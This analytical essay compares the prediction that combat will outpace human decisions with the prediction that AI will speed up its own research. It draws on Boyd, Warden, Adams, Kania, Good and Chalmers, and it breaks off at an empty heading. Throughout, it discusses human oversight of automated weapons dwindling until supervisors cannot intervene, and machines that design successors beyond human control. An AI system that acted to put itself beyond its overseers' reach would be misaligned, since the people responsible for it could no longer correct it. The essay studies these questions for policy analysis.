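# Hyperwar and the battlefield singularity: why defense analysts expect machine speed in combat but doubt it in AI research

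## Two claims about speed: in combat and in AI research

The terms "hyperwar" and "battlefield singularity" both describe a prediction that combat will become too fast for people to make the decisions. The retired US Marine general John Allen and the entrepreneur Amir Husain, who gave hyperwar its present meaning in 2017, defined it as conflict in which human decisions are almost entirely absent from the decision cycle. The battlefield singularity is the point at which human thinking can no longer keep pace with the fighting. The word "singularity" comes from an older argument about computers, in which machines take over the work of designing machines and progress becomes too fast for the people who began it to keep up. In both predictions, a machine takes over a job that people do too slowly, but what happens afterward differs.

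### Boyd's loop

The standard model of combat decisions is the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force fighter pilot who retired as a colonel, developed it in briefings that he revised for the rest of his life. He was using the phrase by the mid-1970s but did not sketch the loop until the early 1990s, according to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*.

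When missiles approach a warship, observation is the radar picking up several fast objects low over the sea. Orientation is working out what they are (missiles, decoys, a returning friendly aircraft) and which will arrive first. The crew then chooses what to shoot at and with what, fires, and checks the radar again to see what is left. They may have a minute or less to do all of this. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, described this case to the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025. US Navy warships have an automated mode for it. Once the crew switches the mode on, the system senses the threats and shoots them down by itself.

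In *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, the posthumous edition of his slides, Boyd (2018) advised working at a faster tempo than the opponent or, better, getting inside the opponent's loop. By the time the opponent has understood one move, the next has changed the situation, so he always has an outdated picture of the fight. Boyd wanted to compress his own side's time and stretch out the enemy's.

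Boyd's theory covered orientation as well as pace. He called orientation "the most important part of the OODA loop" because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. In his full diagram, it includes genetic heritage, cultural traditions, previous experience, new information, and analysis and synthesis. The diagram also has a path labelled "implicit guidance and control", which goes straight from orientation to action without a decision. For example, a crew that has drilled for years responds to a familiar threat without deliberating. The ship's automated mode is perhaps a mechanical version of that path, since people did the orienting beforehand, when they wrote the rules for what counts as a missile.

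INFORMS (2010), the operations research society, warned that people often over-simplify Boyd to "the shorter OODA loop always wins". Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* describes a conflict between two sides, A and B. B's loops are inherently faster, but B has misread the situation, so it acts quickly in the wrong direction and helps A. Boyd would have credited A with the quicker loop, because A controlled the pace of events. Likewise, a ship's defence system that takes one second to mistake a returning helicopter for a missile has a very fast loop, but its speed does not help the crew. Grant Hammond, who edited Boyd's slides, counts knowing when to slow down as part of what Boyd meant by rapidity.

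### The kill chain and the person in it

The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. American officers usually list six: find, fix (pin down the position), track, target (choose a weapon and get clearance), engage, and assess. The chain overlaps with the OODA loop, but it follows the handling of a target, whereas the loop describes how a decision-maker responds to an opponent. A headquarters can run hundreds of chains at once. Aboard the ship, the chain and the loop are nearly the same because the target is the opponent's move. But in a planned bombing campaign, a shorter chain means more strikes in a day whether or not the enemy is racing to decide.

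There are three levels of human involvement in an automated weapon system. With a human in the loop, an officer approves each launch. With a human on the loop, the system launches on its own while the officer watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody is involved once the system is running. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report published by NDTV, describes the US military's revised targeting doctrine of April 2026, which Bloomberg saw. The doctrine distinguishes current systems, in which a human initiates actions, from future ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which is roughly the change from a human in the loop to a human on the loop.

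Human supervision is useful only if the supervisor has time to intervene. If the system fires two seconds after detection, the officer can in principle stop it but in practice will learn about the launch afterwards. A force could therefore be officially on the loop but effectively out of it because the fighting moves too fast.

American policy groups supervised and unsupervised weapons together. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new text drops the word "human" before "operator" but defines an operator as a person. The ship's automated mode faces less review than most autonomous weapons, because supervised systems are exempt from the usual senior-level review if they defend platforms with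 people aboard or stop "time-critical or saturation attacks" on installations (DefenseScoop, 2023). Some writers, as in War on the Rocks, would drop the loop vocabulary altogether because it implies continuous human oversight, which even conventional weapons never had, since nobody can call back an artillery shell after firing it.

### The combat-speed thesis

The claim behind hyperwar is that competition will push combat decisions beyond human speed. It comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

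1. A person needs some minimum time to see, understand and decide, and training does not bring that time to zero.
2. Machines can make some of the same decisions in less time.
3. Between forces that are otherwise alike, the one that decides faster gains an advantage.
4. A force that falls behind must match its rival's speed or accept the disadvantage.
5. Therefore people will lose their place in the decision, in one kind of combat after another, whether or not anyone wants this.

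The phrase "whether or not" makes this a thesis about competition rather than technology. Scharre told Rodriguez that senior American officers want people in the loop, though he added that this is not official US policy, and that the pressure to keep up could override their preference. He cited Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, who asked what the United States would do if its competitors handed decisions to machines that decided worse, but faster. Scharre expects the narrow domain in which machines already control the shooting to grow over several decades, until swarms of drones fight along a whole front and people can only adjust the general guidance, like a coach on the sidelines.

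Work's question is hard to reconcile with Boyd's argument, because the force Work feared, one that makes poor decisions quickly, looks a lot like side B, which lost. Which of them is right seems to depend on how hard it is to orient. A ship facing a sea-skimming missile has little to work out, so almost all the advantage lies in time, but a commander facing an army that may be feinting, or a government that may be about to back down, has a great deal to understand. The political scientist James Johnson draws the line in about the same place. In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), he argued that machine learning cannot reliably take over orientation in command, where situations are new and information is poor, and that the spread of AI will make human judgment more important. He also reported the criticism that Boyd's loop fits air-to-air combat but offers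 little on civil wars or nuclear brinkmanship. The premise that the faster side gains is therefore close to safe for the ship but open to dispute for a general staff, and anyone who holds the thesis needs to estimate how much of combat resembles the ship's case.

### Good's argument and the research-speed thesis

The other claim goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed building a machine with the intelligence of a "baby Newton", educating it, teaching it how it was built, and asking it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". He expected science to develop explosively after that, by which he meant far faster than any science ever had.

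The famous version of the argument is in Good (1966), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which most people date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In an earlier essay, Good guessed that the machine would arrive in 1978, and in the later one he thought it more probable than not that it would arrive within the twentieth century. Both predictions were wrong, which counts against his forecasting but doesn't affect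 his argument.

Laid out like the combat claim, it runs:

1. AI research is work that minds do.
2. Machines may come to do that work, as well as people and then better.
3. Better machines do it better, so they produce improvements that people would have reached later or not at all.
4. Therefore, once machines do AI research, AI progress itself will accelerate.

This is the research-speed thesis. The intelligence explosion is its strong form, in which each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

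The philosopher David Chalmers analyzed the argument more carefully than Good had. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) identified the crucial assumption in the step from better machines to better research, which he called the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis can fail because a more intelligent system need not be a better designer, or because returns may diminish. If, for example, a 10 percent gain in intelligence yields 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on, machines keep improving machines forever, but the total never gets much more than 21 percent above the starting point. Later writers expressed the proportionality condition as an equation. The editor of Good's 1962 essay had raised a different doubt, that some scientific problems might be so intractable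 that even a very good artificial intelligence would make slow progress on them.

Chalmers also distinguished the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion," which needs no gain in intelligence. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and the designers are themselves programs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. Physics rules out completing the series, as Chalmers said, but it allows a good many of the early doublings.

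### Where the two claims part

In both cases a person is the slowest step in a process that has otherwise sped up, and rivalry with an enemy force, or with a competing laboratory or state, creates pressure to remove that person. Rivalry matters less in research, because a laboratory with no competitors would still get any acceleration that is possible, while a navy with no enemies has no reason to hurry. Good's argument involves no rivalry, and in his 1962 essay he imagined an American and a Russian machine meeting at a summit conference and deciding to connect themselves into one.

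The larger difference is that completing one loop in combat does not make the next one faster. Suppose automation cuts the ship's loop from twenty seconds to two. The ship now survives attacks that would have sunk it, but each later loop still takes two seconds, because shooting down a missile does not speed up the radar, the software or the interceptor. In Chalmers's series, by contrast, the intervals shrink because each round improves the system that carries out the next.

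Boyd's own theory complicates this a little. He held, as Johnson stresses, that present loops shape future orientation, so a force learns as it fights and may well recognize the next attack sooner. A side that gets inside the enemy's loop also slows the enemy down, which makes it easier to stay inside. Both effects can build on themselves for a time. But the interceptor's flight time and the limits of the equipment soon restrict how much learning can shorten the loop, and the enemy can't be slowed any further once he collapses. Reaching a loop of half a second takes research, because someone has to design a better system.

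Chalmers calls a capacity self-amplifying if having more of it brings a proportionate or greater increase in the ability to create systems that have it. Programming ability might qualify. He listed the capacity to create weapons among capacities that, in many or most cases, are not self-amplifying and would grow explosively only if they increased along with one that is. On that view, faster AI research could eventually give armies faster weapons, but faster weapons would not speed up research.

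The two theses also require different machines. Narrow AI is a system built for a limited set of tasks. Wilks (2019) gave as examples systems that do arithmetic, play champion-level chess and Go, or land planes in fog. The ship's defence system is another. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that matches people across most cognitive work, though definitions vary by author. Good's ultraintelligent machine would be more capable still. The combat-speed thesis needs only narrow AI, at least for fights like the ship's. People commonly tie the research-speed thesis to AGI, but Chalmers pointed out that a system well below human level overall could in principle start the process if it could improve itself or design better successors. Someone who thinks AGI is remote therefore still has to answer the research-speed thesis.

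Many defense analysts appear to accept the first thesis and doubt the second. The question is why, and whether the difference between the two loops is a good enough reason. But "defense analysts" is a loose label. It covers serving officers, civilian officials, think-tank researchers and academics, who disagree even about much simpler matters. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, then a division chief in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a human within the decision cycle. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, said he was "simply wrong". Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, still found no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. It is also hard to tell what analysts think when they write about hyperwar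 and never mention AI research, since they may doubt the second thesis or may not have considered it.

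## 1991 to 2014: the first predictions that combat would become too fast for people

After the 1991 Gulf War, American air power theorists used the word "hyperwar" for a style of bombing campaign in which people chose the targets well in advance. The prediction now associated with the word, that combat would become too fast for human decisions, developed separately over the next ten years. By then, warships and missile batteries had been able to fire without human approval for some time.

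### Warden's hyperwar

Colonel John Warden was a key planner of the air campaign against Iraq. His chapter in *Battlefield of the Future*, edited by Schneider and Grinter (1998), describes an enemy state as five rings, with the leadership at the center, followed by essentials such as electricity and oil, then infrastructure, the population, and finally the armed forces on the outside. Most earlier bombing hit targets one after another, which let the defenders concentrate their guns and repair crews where the bombs were falling. Warden wanted to hit so many vital targets at nearly the same time that the enemy could not repair them. He estimated that a state has a few hundred such targets, each with about ten points to aim at, so a few thousand accurate hits might paralyze a country.

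He thought the war with Iraq had proved the point. The coalition attacked more than a hundred key targets within minutes, and in the first 24 hours it struck three times as many targets as the US Eighth Air Force had hit in Germany in all of 1943.

Warden mostly called this parallel war, and wrote of a "hyperwar arsenal" that only the United States possessed. Colonel Richard Szafranski, who criticized the theory in the next chapter, came closer to defining hyperwar, as the result of parallel attacks that are simultaneous or very fast. The attacks were fast, but planners had months to choose the targets, and Warden insisted that they choose carefully. He wanted flatter headquarters, with people making decisions at very low levels. Allen and Husain later used "hyperwar" to mean war in which human decisions almost disappear from the OODA loop, and *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*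 uses the word in the same sense.

The slow part of the 1991 air campaign was assessing bomb damage. Edward Luttwak, a strategist writing in *The Future of Airpower*, a 1992 book on the war, explained that an enemy starts working around the damage as soon as the bombing begins, so planners have to keep revising the target list. Any delay in damage reports therefore makes the attack less effective. Luttwak saw signs that this feedback, from collecting the evidence to distributing the analysis, was the greatest weakness of the air war. He attributed the delay to institutional arrangements. That is a different problem from slow human reflexes, and an air force could have fixed much of it without removing anyone from the decision to strike.

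Warden believed that Saddam Hussein failed for several weeks to understand how badly the bombing was hurting him, partly because the first strikes had destroyed the communications that would have carried the damage reports. The planners had intended to send him accurate accounts of his losses but never managed to. A leader gives in when he understands his position, so an attacker who moves too fast for the enemy to follow may have to wait for the enemy's leader to realize how much he has lost.

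Szafranski doubted that much of this was new. American nuclear war plans had long called for striking leadership, industry and armed forces quickly and all at once. He expected the method to work against weak industrial states, which have power stations and headquarters to bomb, but to be of little use against insurgents or leaders who command from scattered laptops. Both men argued about what to bomb and how quickly, and neither proposed letting a machine decide.

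### Kurzweil's column for librarians

In *May the Smartest Machine Win*, a column for *Library Journal*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (1993) predicted that, several decades into the twenty-first century, missiles and pilotless aircraft would fight similar enemy weapons and use their whole range of tactics within seconds or even milliseconds. Human reflexes would no longer be the main factor in the outcome, and the side with the better electronics and software would win.

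Kurzweil argued for taking people out of the aircraft because they cannot survive the most abrupt turns it could make, and out of the decision because even a pilot on the ground is too slow for an exchange that lasts milliseconds. He also warned that an enemy might take over the radio link that remote control needs. An aircraft that makes its own tactical decisions is less exposed to that danger, though he didn't say so.

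Kurzweil admitted the task was hard. A computer can work out every possible game of tic-tac-toe but not of chess. Even so, by 1993 brute search had made the fastest computers so strong at chess that perhaps only one or two dozen people could still beat them. He thought combat was harder still, since weapons would have to abstract knowledge, recognize patterns and devise their own tactics. His forecast therefore depended on abilities that no weapon of the time had. A ship's defence system needs much less, because it follows rules that people wrote beforehand.

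### Adams and the decline of human decisionmaking

Thomas Adams made the fullest early case that combat would become too fast for people, in *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College. He was a retired US Army lieutenant colonel with a doctorate in political science and had specialized in military intelligence with special operations forces, according to *About the Contributors*, a publisher's biographical note.

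In Adams's first version of the argument, people still made the decisions. In *The Real Military Revolution*, Adams (2000) discussed the Army's plan to give each soldier a computer, radios and a helmet display. He imagined a city fight in which a single squad has its own flying and crawling robots, all sending back information. Commanders would not be able to absorb the reports or answer requests in time, so squads and even individual soldiers would have to decide for themselves.

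A year later, Adams (2001) argued in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* that soldiers would also run out of time. He expected coming weapons to be "too fast, too small, too numerous" for people to direct, and to create an environment too complex for people to manage. These are separate problems, and some are easier to get around than others.

Directed-energy weapons, such as lasers, are the extreme case of speed. Light crosses ten kilometers in about 33 millionths of a second, so there is no warning between the shot and its arrival. The beam may need to stay on the target for some seconds to do damage, which leaves time for countermeasures only if they start almost at once. Small weapons can't carry a person, and steering each one by hand would be impractical. Large numbers of weapons also strain their supervisors. If a hundred small aircraft each need a decision once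 a minute, and each decision takes a person ten seconds, the force needs about 17 people working without a break. An army could hire that many, though they would not be enough if the enemy sent a thousand aircraft. Hiring more people would not help against a laser, because nobody can react before the beam arrives.

Adams also cited data overload. If sensors collect more than anyone can read, software has to select what the officer sees. The officer then approves a recommendation using a summary prepared by the same software, without enough time to check the underlying data. Adams thought people might lose the ability to use their authority and keep it only as a symbol.

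In Adams's account, this happens step by step, and nobody has to choose the result. An air-defence battery, for example, might first use a computer to sort the radar returns because there are too many for the crew. Later the computer ranks the threats and recommends which to shoot. The officers find that they nearly always agree and that agreeing takes time, so the commander lets the system fire unless someone objects. Then the enemy's missiles get faster, leaving only a second or two to object. Each change is sensible when it is made, and the chain of command stays the same on paper. He expected people to keep control of the aims of a war and perhaps, at the extreme, only of the decision to enter one.

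Adams's argument contains nearly the whole combat-speed thesis, sixteen years before Allen and Husain's article, and it doesn't depend on machine learning. But it lacked evidence about how well the automation would work. Adams reasoned from weapons under development, and development programs show what armed forces want more reliably than what they will get. *Parameters* reprinted the article as Adams (2011), so its editors evidently thought the argument had lasted.

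### How an automatic defence works

Adams's argument was believable partly because navies had already accepted it for defense against missiles and aircraft. In 1980 the US Navy began fitting ships with Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun with its own radars and computer. The first ship with Aegis, a larger system that controls missiles, followed in 1983. The Army fielded Patriot, a ground-based missile system with an automatic mode, in the same decade.

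Phalanx is the simplest of them to follow. One radar searches the area around the ship. When it detects an object, the computer measures the object's distance, direction and speed, then checks whether it is approaching, whether it is moving fast enough to be a threat, and whether its path will bring it close to the ship. If the object meets all three conditions, a second radar tracks it while the computer predicts where it will be when the shells arrive. Once it is in range, the gun fires 50 to 75 rounds a second, depending on the model. This radar follows both the shells and the target, so the computer can measure how far the shells miss and correct the aim while the gun is still firing. When the target breaks up or turns away, the gun stops and the search begins again.

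In automatic mode, nobody approves any of these steps. The system tests only how an object is moving and cannot tell who is flying it or why. That works at sea when friendly aircraft keep clear and few harmless objects fly fast and low straight at a warship.

A ship may need a computer to decide when to fire because a fast missile can arrive before the crew has decided. Suppose a ship detects a missile at 25 kilometers and the crew needs 30 seconds to decide. At 300 meters a second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile takes about 83 seconds to arrive. It is still 16 kilometers away when the crew decides, and an interceptor averaging 1,000 meters a second would meet it about 12 kilometers from the ship. A missile traveling at 1,000 meters a second would arrive in 25 seconds, five seconds before the crew had decided. If a computer made the decision in two seconds, this faster missile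 would still be 23 kilometers away when the interceptor launched, and the two would meet about 11.5 kilometers from the ship.

Training would help a little. A crew that cut its decision time to 20 seconds would launch its interceptor when the fast missile was five kilometers away and reach it at two and a half, with no time for a second try. Several missiles arriving together would also leave the crew too little time. If four of the slower missiles arrive at once and the crew takes 30 seconds to decide on each, it will finish only two decisions before the other two missiles hit.

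A better radar on the ship would not solve the problem, because the curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile. The usual approximation for a radar's maximum detection distance in kilometers is 4.12 times the sum of the square roots of the radar's and target's heights in meters. A radar 20 meters up can detect a missile flying at five meters from about 28 kilometers away. Doubling the radar's height extends that to about 35 kilometers, which adds less than eight seconds of warning against the fast missile. A radar aircraft overhead can detect missiles from much farther away and could give the crew minutes. So a navy that wants people to decide can sometimes give them more warning instead of automating the decision, but it has to keep an aircraft in the air all the time, which is expensive.

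### The Patriot incidents of 2003

Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On March 23, a battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a returning British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew, which had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen. On April 2, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system reported a ballistic missile. Between these incidents, an American F-16 pilot found that a Patriot radar had locked on to him and fired a missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

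The Tornado case is more instructive for the debate about human control because a person authorized the shot. The British inquiry blamed overly broad rules for recognizing radar-homing missiles, a probable failure of the Tornado's identification signal, and the battery's lack of communications that would have given it a wider picture. It also found that Patriot crews trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew had a minute, much longer than the 25 seconds in the ship example, but they had little to check the computer's answer against. Adams had described roughly this situation two years earlier, in which an officer approves a conclusion he cannot test.

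The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, noted that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack. In 2003, however, Patriot had only nine missiles to engage, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Even a classifier that mistook only one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile would produce about four false alarms alongside nine real attacks, so nearly a third of its warnings would be wrong. The board wanted operators to have more involvement and control.

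Patriot's record therefore supports the combat-speed thesis but also shows its limits. The system successfully engaged its intended targets, missiles that a slower process might have let through. But the two fatal errors were errors of orientation, in Boyd's sense, and would only have happened sooner with a faster loop. They occurred in the kind of combat that should suit automation best, once friendly aircraft were in the same airspace as the targets.

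### The Air Force plans for 2047

The US Air Force still planned for more autonomy. Its secretary and chief of staff approved a plan for unmanned aircraft covering 2009 to 2047 (US Air Force, *Air Force leaders roll out UAS flight plan*, 2009). Mathewson, who headed the task force that developed the plan, listed among its assumptions that unmanned aircraft were compelling where "the human is a limitation to mission success" (*AF UAS Flight Plan 2009-2047*, 2009).

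U.S. Air Force planners expected the technology aboard an aircraft in 2047 to observe, evaluate and act within microseconds or nanoseconds, according to Computerwoche's *U.S. Air Force foretells drone that can make attack decisions on its own*. People would increasingly be "on the loop", and advances in AI would let the system make combat decisions without necessarily needing human input. People would keep the authority and ability to override the system, as Engadget's *US Air Force says decision-making attack drones will be here by 2047* (2009) noted. The plan did not forecast the end of manned aviation, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Roadmap for Robotics*.

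At those speeds a supervisor could only call off the mission or prevent the next attack, because a person takes at least a few tenths of a second to react. Acting in microseconds rather than hundredths of a second is also mostly irrelevant to combat. A missile at 1,000 meters a second moves one millimeter in a microsecond and ten meters in a hundredth of a second, a difference a defender would hardly notice. Nearly all the benefit comes from cutting half a minute to a second or two, and a commander could perhaps give up some of the remaining speed to allow a human check.

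In 2010 the Air Force's chief scientist, Werner Dahm, went further in *Technology Horizons*, a study of the research the service should pursue over the next two decades. He predicted that by 2030 machines would have improved so much that people would be the weakest component in a wide range of systems. He argued that people were increasingly unable to handle the volumes of data and the decision speeds involved. His remedies included linking people more closely with machines, directly augmenting human performance, and giving machines more autonomy.

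Dahm also argued that autonomy was held back by the lack of an adequate way to verify it. Engineers could already build highly autonomous systems, but software that adapts to its surroundings can get into far more situations than anyone can test. Without a way to establish that such systems could be trusted, the Air Force could certify only fairly low levels of autonomy. If he was right, machine speed in combat was limited by the time it took to prove a system safe to use, and making the system faster would not shorten that time.

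### What they assumed about research and procurement

Most of these writers treated the pace of invention as outside their subject. Warden expected the lessons of 1991 to be useful for the next quarter-century or more. The 2009 plan set out 38 years of development and assumed that industry would deliver the technology in time. Less than five years later, the US Air Force's *RPA Vector* (2014) replaced it with a new plan that ran to 2038. Directed energy, Adams's clearest example of speed, arrived later than its supporters had hoped. The Pentagon canceled its airborne laser in 2011, the year of the reprint, after about fifteen years of work.

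Kurzweil, who later became the best-known prophet of the technological singularity, thought machines would do the fighting but wrote that people would create the military technology for at least the next half century, to 2043 or later. He predicted this even though he expected computing power to keep growing exponentially and technological change to keep accelerating. Engineers would design each generation of weapons to exploit the weaknesses of the last, with help from specialist librarians who knew the technical literature. He was writing for librarians, which may explain some of that emphasis.

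Adams is the exception, because he expected machines to take over combat decisions and also came close to the research-speed thesis. In *Radical Destabilizing Effects of New Technologies* (1998), published three years before his article on decisionmaking, he complained that military thinkers ignored technology beyond its short-term use in weapons. He argued that computing, biotechnology and nanotechnology were speeding one another up, and that each improvement in computing became the foundation for the next. He expected them to bring humanity to an "event horizon", a term borrowed from the physics of black holes, beyond which nobody could guess the result. But in his account, people still did the research, with better computers and more customers for their results.

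## 2015 to 2017: the battlefield singularity and hyperwar get their names

Adams had made most of the case for machine-speed combat by 2001, but the idea had no settled name until a Chinese military author wrote of a battlefield "singularity" in 2016 and Allen and Husain redefined "hyperwar" in 2017. By then, machine learning had made the argument more believable, and American and Chinese writers were studying each other's military plans for it.

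### The Third Offset and Work's question

In Pentagon language, an offset is a technological advantage that makes up for an opponent's strength elsewhere. The United States relied on nuclear weapons for this in the 1950s, and later on precision weapons, stealth and information technology. By the mid-2010s rivals had precision weapons too. *Fast Followers, Learning Machines, and the Third Offset Strategy* (Sadler, 2016) listed this among the trends forcing the Defense Department to rethink how it fights. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, promoted a Third Offset based on AI and robotics.

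*Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) lists the five parts of Work's plan: learning machines, human-machine collaboration, machine-assisted human operations, human-machine combat teaming, and autonomous weapons, all connected in one network. Most of these still involve a person. Collaboration might mean software that advises a commander, and teaming might mean a piloted aircraft flying with several drones. Officials called the combination of human and machine a centaur, after the half-human creature of Greek myth, and described people as the main American advantage.

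Pentagon leaders also promised to keep people in charge. Ashton Carter, the secretary of defense, said the American military would "never" pursue true autonomy. General Paul Selva, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unreasonable to let robots decide whether to take a human life.

Work doubted the promise would survive competition. He thought authoritarian governments saw people as the weak point in any system, and he expected them to prefer full automation. That was why he asked about rivals whose machines make worse decisions but make them faster.

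A simple duel between two ships shows why that would be a problem. Suppose the first correct shot wins. One ship uses a machine that fires after two seconds and is right 60 percent of the time. The other waits 30 seconds for its crew, who are right 95 percent of the time. If each ship has one shot, the machine wins 60 percent of the duels and the crew wins 38 percent. The two would have equal chances if the machine were right only 49 percent of the time. If the machine could fire every two seconds, it would get 14 shots before the crew's first, and would win about 96 percent of the time even if each shot had only a 20 percent chance of being right.

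But that last figure assumes that each shot is independent of the others. A machine that has mistaken a decoy for a ship will probably make the same mistake 14 times, because its software has not changed. The example also assumes that a wrong shot only wastes time, but Patriot batteries killed allied airmen in 2003. Work's worry is therefore most serious when both sides know that they are at war and what they are shooting at, and less serious when ships meet in a crisis and a wrong shot could start the war. Kania left open whether, and when, more autonomy would give a clear advantage.

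### AlphaGo and the Chinese military

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go by four games to one. Two leading Chinese players, Nie Weiping and Ke Jie, had expected Lee to win easily, according to *奇点降临* ("The Singularity Arrives"), a 2016 essay in a Chinese science magazine. AlphaGo beat Ke in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017 (Kania, *AlphaGo and Beyond*, 2017).

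The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has little combat experience and has usually studied other countries' wars, but Kania found that the Go match had shaped its ideas about AI more than any war had. Scholars from its leading academies held a workshop on what the match meant for military command, and the journal *China Military Science* published a summary in early April 2016. In August the Joint Staff Department, part of the high command, cited AlphaGo as evidence of what AI could do for command and planning. Two writers in the *PLA Daily* compared the Go board to a battlefield and the player to a commander.

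The comparison is doubtful. Go players see the whole board, know all the rules and agree on what counts as winning, while a commander often lacks all three. Go players also take turns, so answering faster saves time on the clock but gives no extra moves or other advantage. AlphaGo won because it chose better moves. Its victory is evidence that machines can make some difficult decisions well, but it isn't evidence about whether the faster side wins a war.

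Even so, better judgment would matter to the combat-speed thesis, because the main objection to machine command is that software cannot orient itself in confusing situations. AlphaGo, which beat Lee, had at least learned to judge very complicated positions. But it learned from a large store of human games and could play itself as often as its designers liked. According to Kania, PLA researchers acknowledged that they lacked comparable data. Good data was hard to collect on their own forces and much harder to collect on a likely enemy.

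In September 2017 an AI system called CASIA-Prophet 1.0 beat teams of people seven to one in a Chinese war-gaming contest. The result shows that the software was good at the contest, whose rules people had written. To be useful in war, it would also have to cope with enemy actions that the designers had left out.

PLA authors also studied Deep Green, a mid-2000s project at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It was meant to generate possible plans, predict how each would turn out and keep updating the forecasts, so that a commander would already have considered the next decision when it arrived. The goal, in Boyd's language, was to keep the enemy inside the American decision cycle. Deep Green was a milder form of acceleration than the one Work feared, because it left the choice to the commander.

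### The singularity on the battlefield

Chen Hanghui, of the PLA's Nanjing Army Command College, published the article the new term came from on March 18, 2016, three days after AlphaGo's last game against Lee. Its title, in Kania's translation, was "Artificial Intelligence: Disruptively Changing the Rules of the Game." By her account, Chen expected AI and closer links between people and machines to speed up decisions and operations until they reached the singularity, the point at which the human mind could no longer keep up.

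Commanders could then no longer take part in every decision. They would move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", keeping final authority while machines made the individual choices. Intelligent machines would become the main fighters, and people would remain as planners, administrators and commanders. Adams had described a similar future, though he was more pessimistic about how much that authority would be worth.

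Kania attributes the idea to "certain PLA thinkers," but her notes on the singularity cite only Chen. Others wrote about related ideas. A Chinese defense industry expert described an "OODA 2.0," in which machines gather and analyze information, and expected AI to bring an "OODA 3.0." Several authors imagined "light warfare," in which autonomous systems would use directed-energy weapons and real-time information to attack with no delay. These writings show interest in faster combat, but one article is weak evidence that the PLA as an institution expected a singularity. Kania found no formal PLA strategy for AI and warned that its officers probably disagreed.

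She went further than Chen, who by her account had kept people on the loop. She suggested that the PLA might be less reluctant than the American military to take people out of the loop altogether, and that some PLA thinkers recognized that future war could require it. The two positions may be much the same in practice if the fighting moves too fast to supervise, but Chinese authors may not have accepted that conclusion about Chen's forecast.

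Kania had reasons for her suspicion. PLA authors had written little about the legal and ethical problems of autonomous weapons. Senior officers also distrusted their subordinates, and the PLA had trouble recruiting well-educated personnel, so machines might look like a solution to both problems. But she saw that commanders who distrust their officers enough to bypass them and control small units directly may not want to hand decisions to software either. The Communist Party, which insists on controlling the army, has even more reason to be careful. In 2017 the Chinese company Tencent shut down two chatbots after they generated criticism of the Party. Work, who expected authoritarian governments to drift toward full automation, took account of their distrust of people but gave too little weight to their fear of losing control.

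She also thought the PLA tended toward "perhaps irrational enthusiasm" about AI. Some Chinese authors also urged caution. Two warned that AI was not "all powerful" and that the military should choose applications to fit real needs. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the science and technology commission of China's top military body, expected a military revolution but thought the highest form of intelligence would combine people and machines.

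Kania uses "AI" to mean narrow AI, so the battlefield singularity in her report does not require a machine that improves itself. *奇点降临*, the essay on the Go match, used the same Chinese word, *qidian*, for something much closer to Good's argument. It defined the true singularity as the moment when a computer can design a better computer, or a program can produce a more powerful program. After that, hardware and software would develop explosively and people would no longer play the leading role. The essay claimed that deep learning, the method behind AlphaGo, had already come close to that point or passed it, because programs that use it improve by learning.

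That claim conflates two kinds of improvement. AlphaGo became better at Go by adjusting the numbers inside its networks, but DeepMind's engineers had designed the networks and the training method. Playing better did not make it better at designing Go programs. Even according to the essay, the basic learning mechanism had changed little. Still, within weeks of the same match, one Chinese author used "singularity" to mean machines that outpace commanders, while in another source it meant machines that take over their own design.

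The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* on November 28, 2017. Much of the Chinese thinking it described had come from the United States, though American readers could easily take the term "battlefield singularity" as a sign of where Chinese thinking was heading. Kania pointed out that PLA writers had read about the Third Offset, knew Boyd's loop well, and had mostly adapted their terms for human-machine cooperation from American writing. Because the Chinese had not reached their predictions independently, the similarity to American predictions is weak evidence that both were right. It may be better evidence of how a race begins, with each country citing the other's interest as a reason for its own.

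### The two destroyers of "On Hyperwar"

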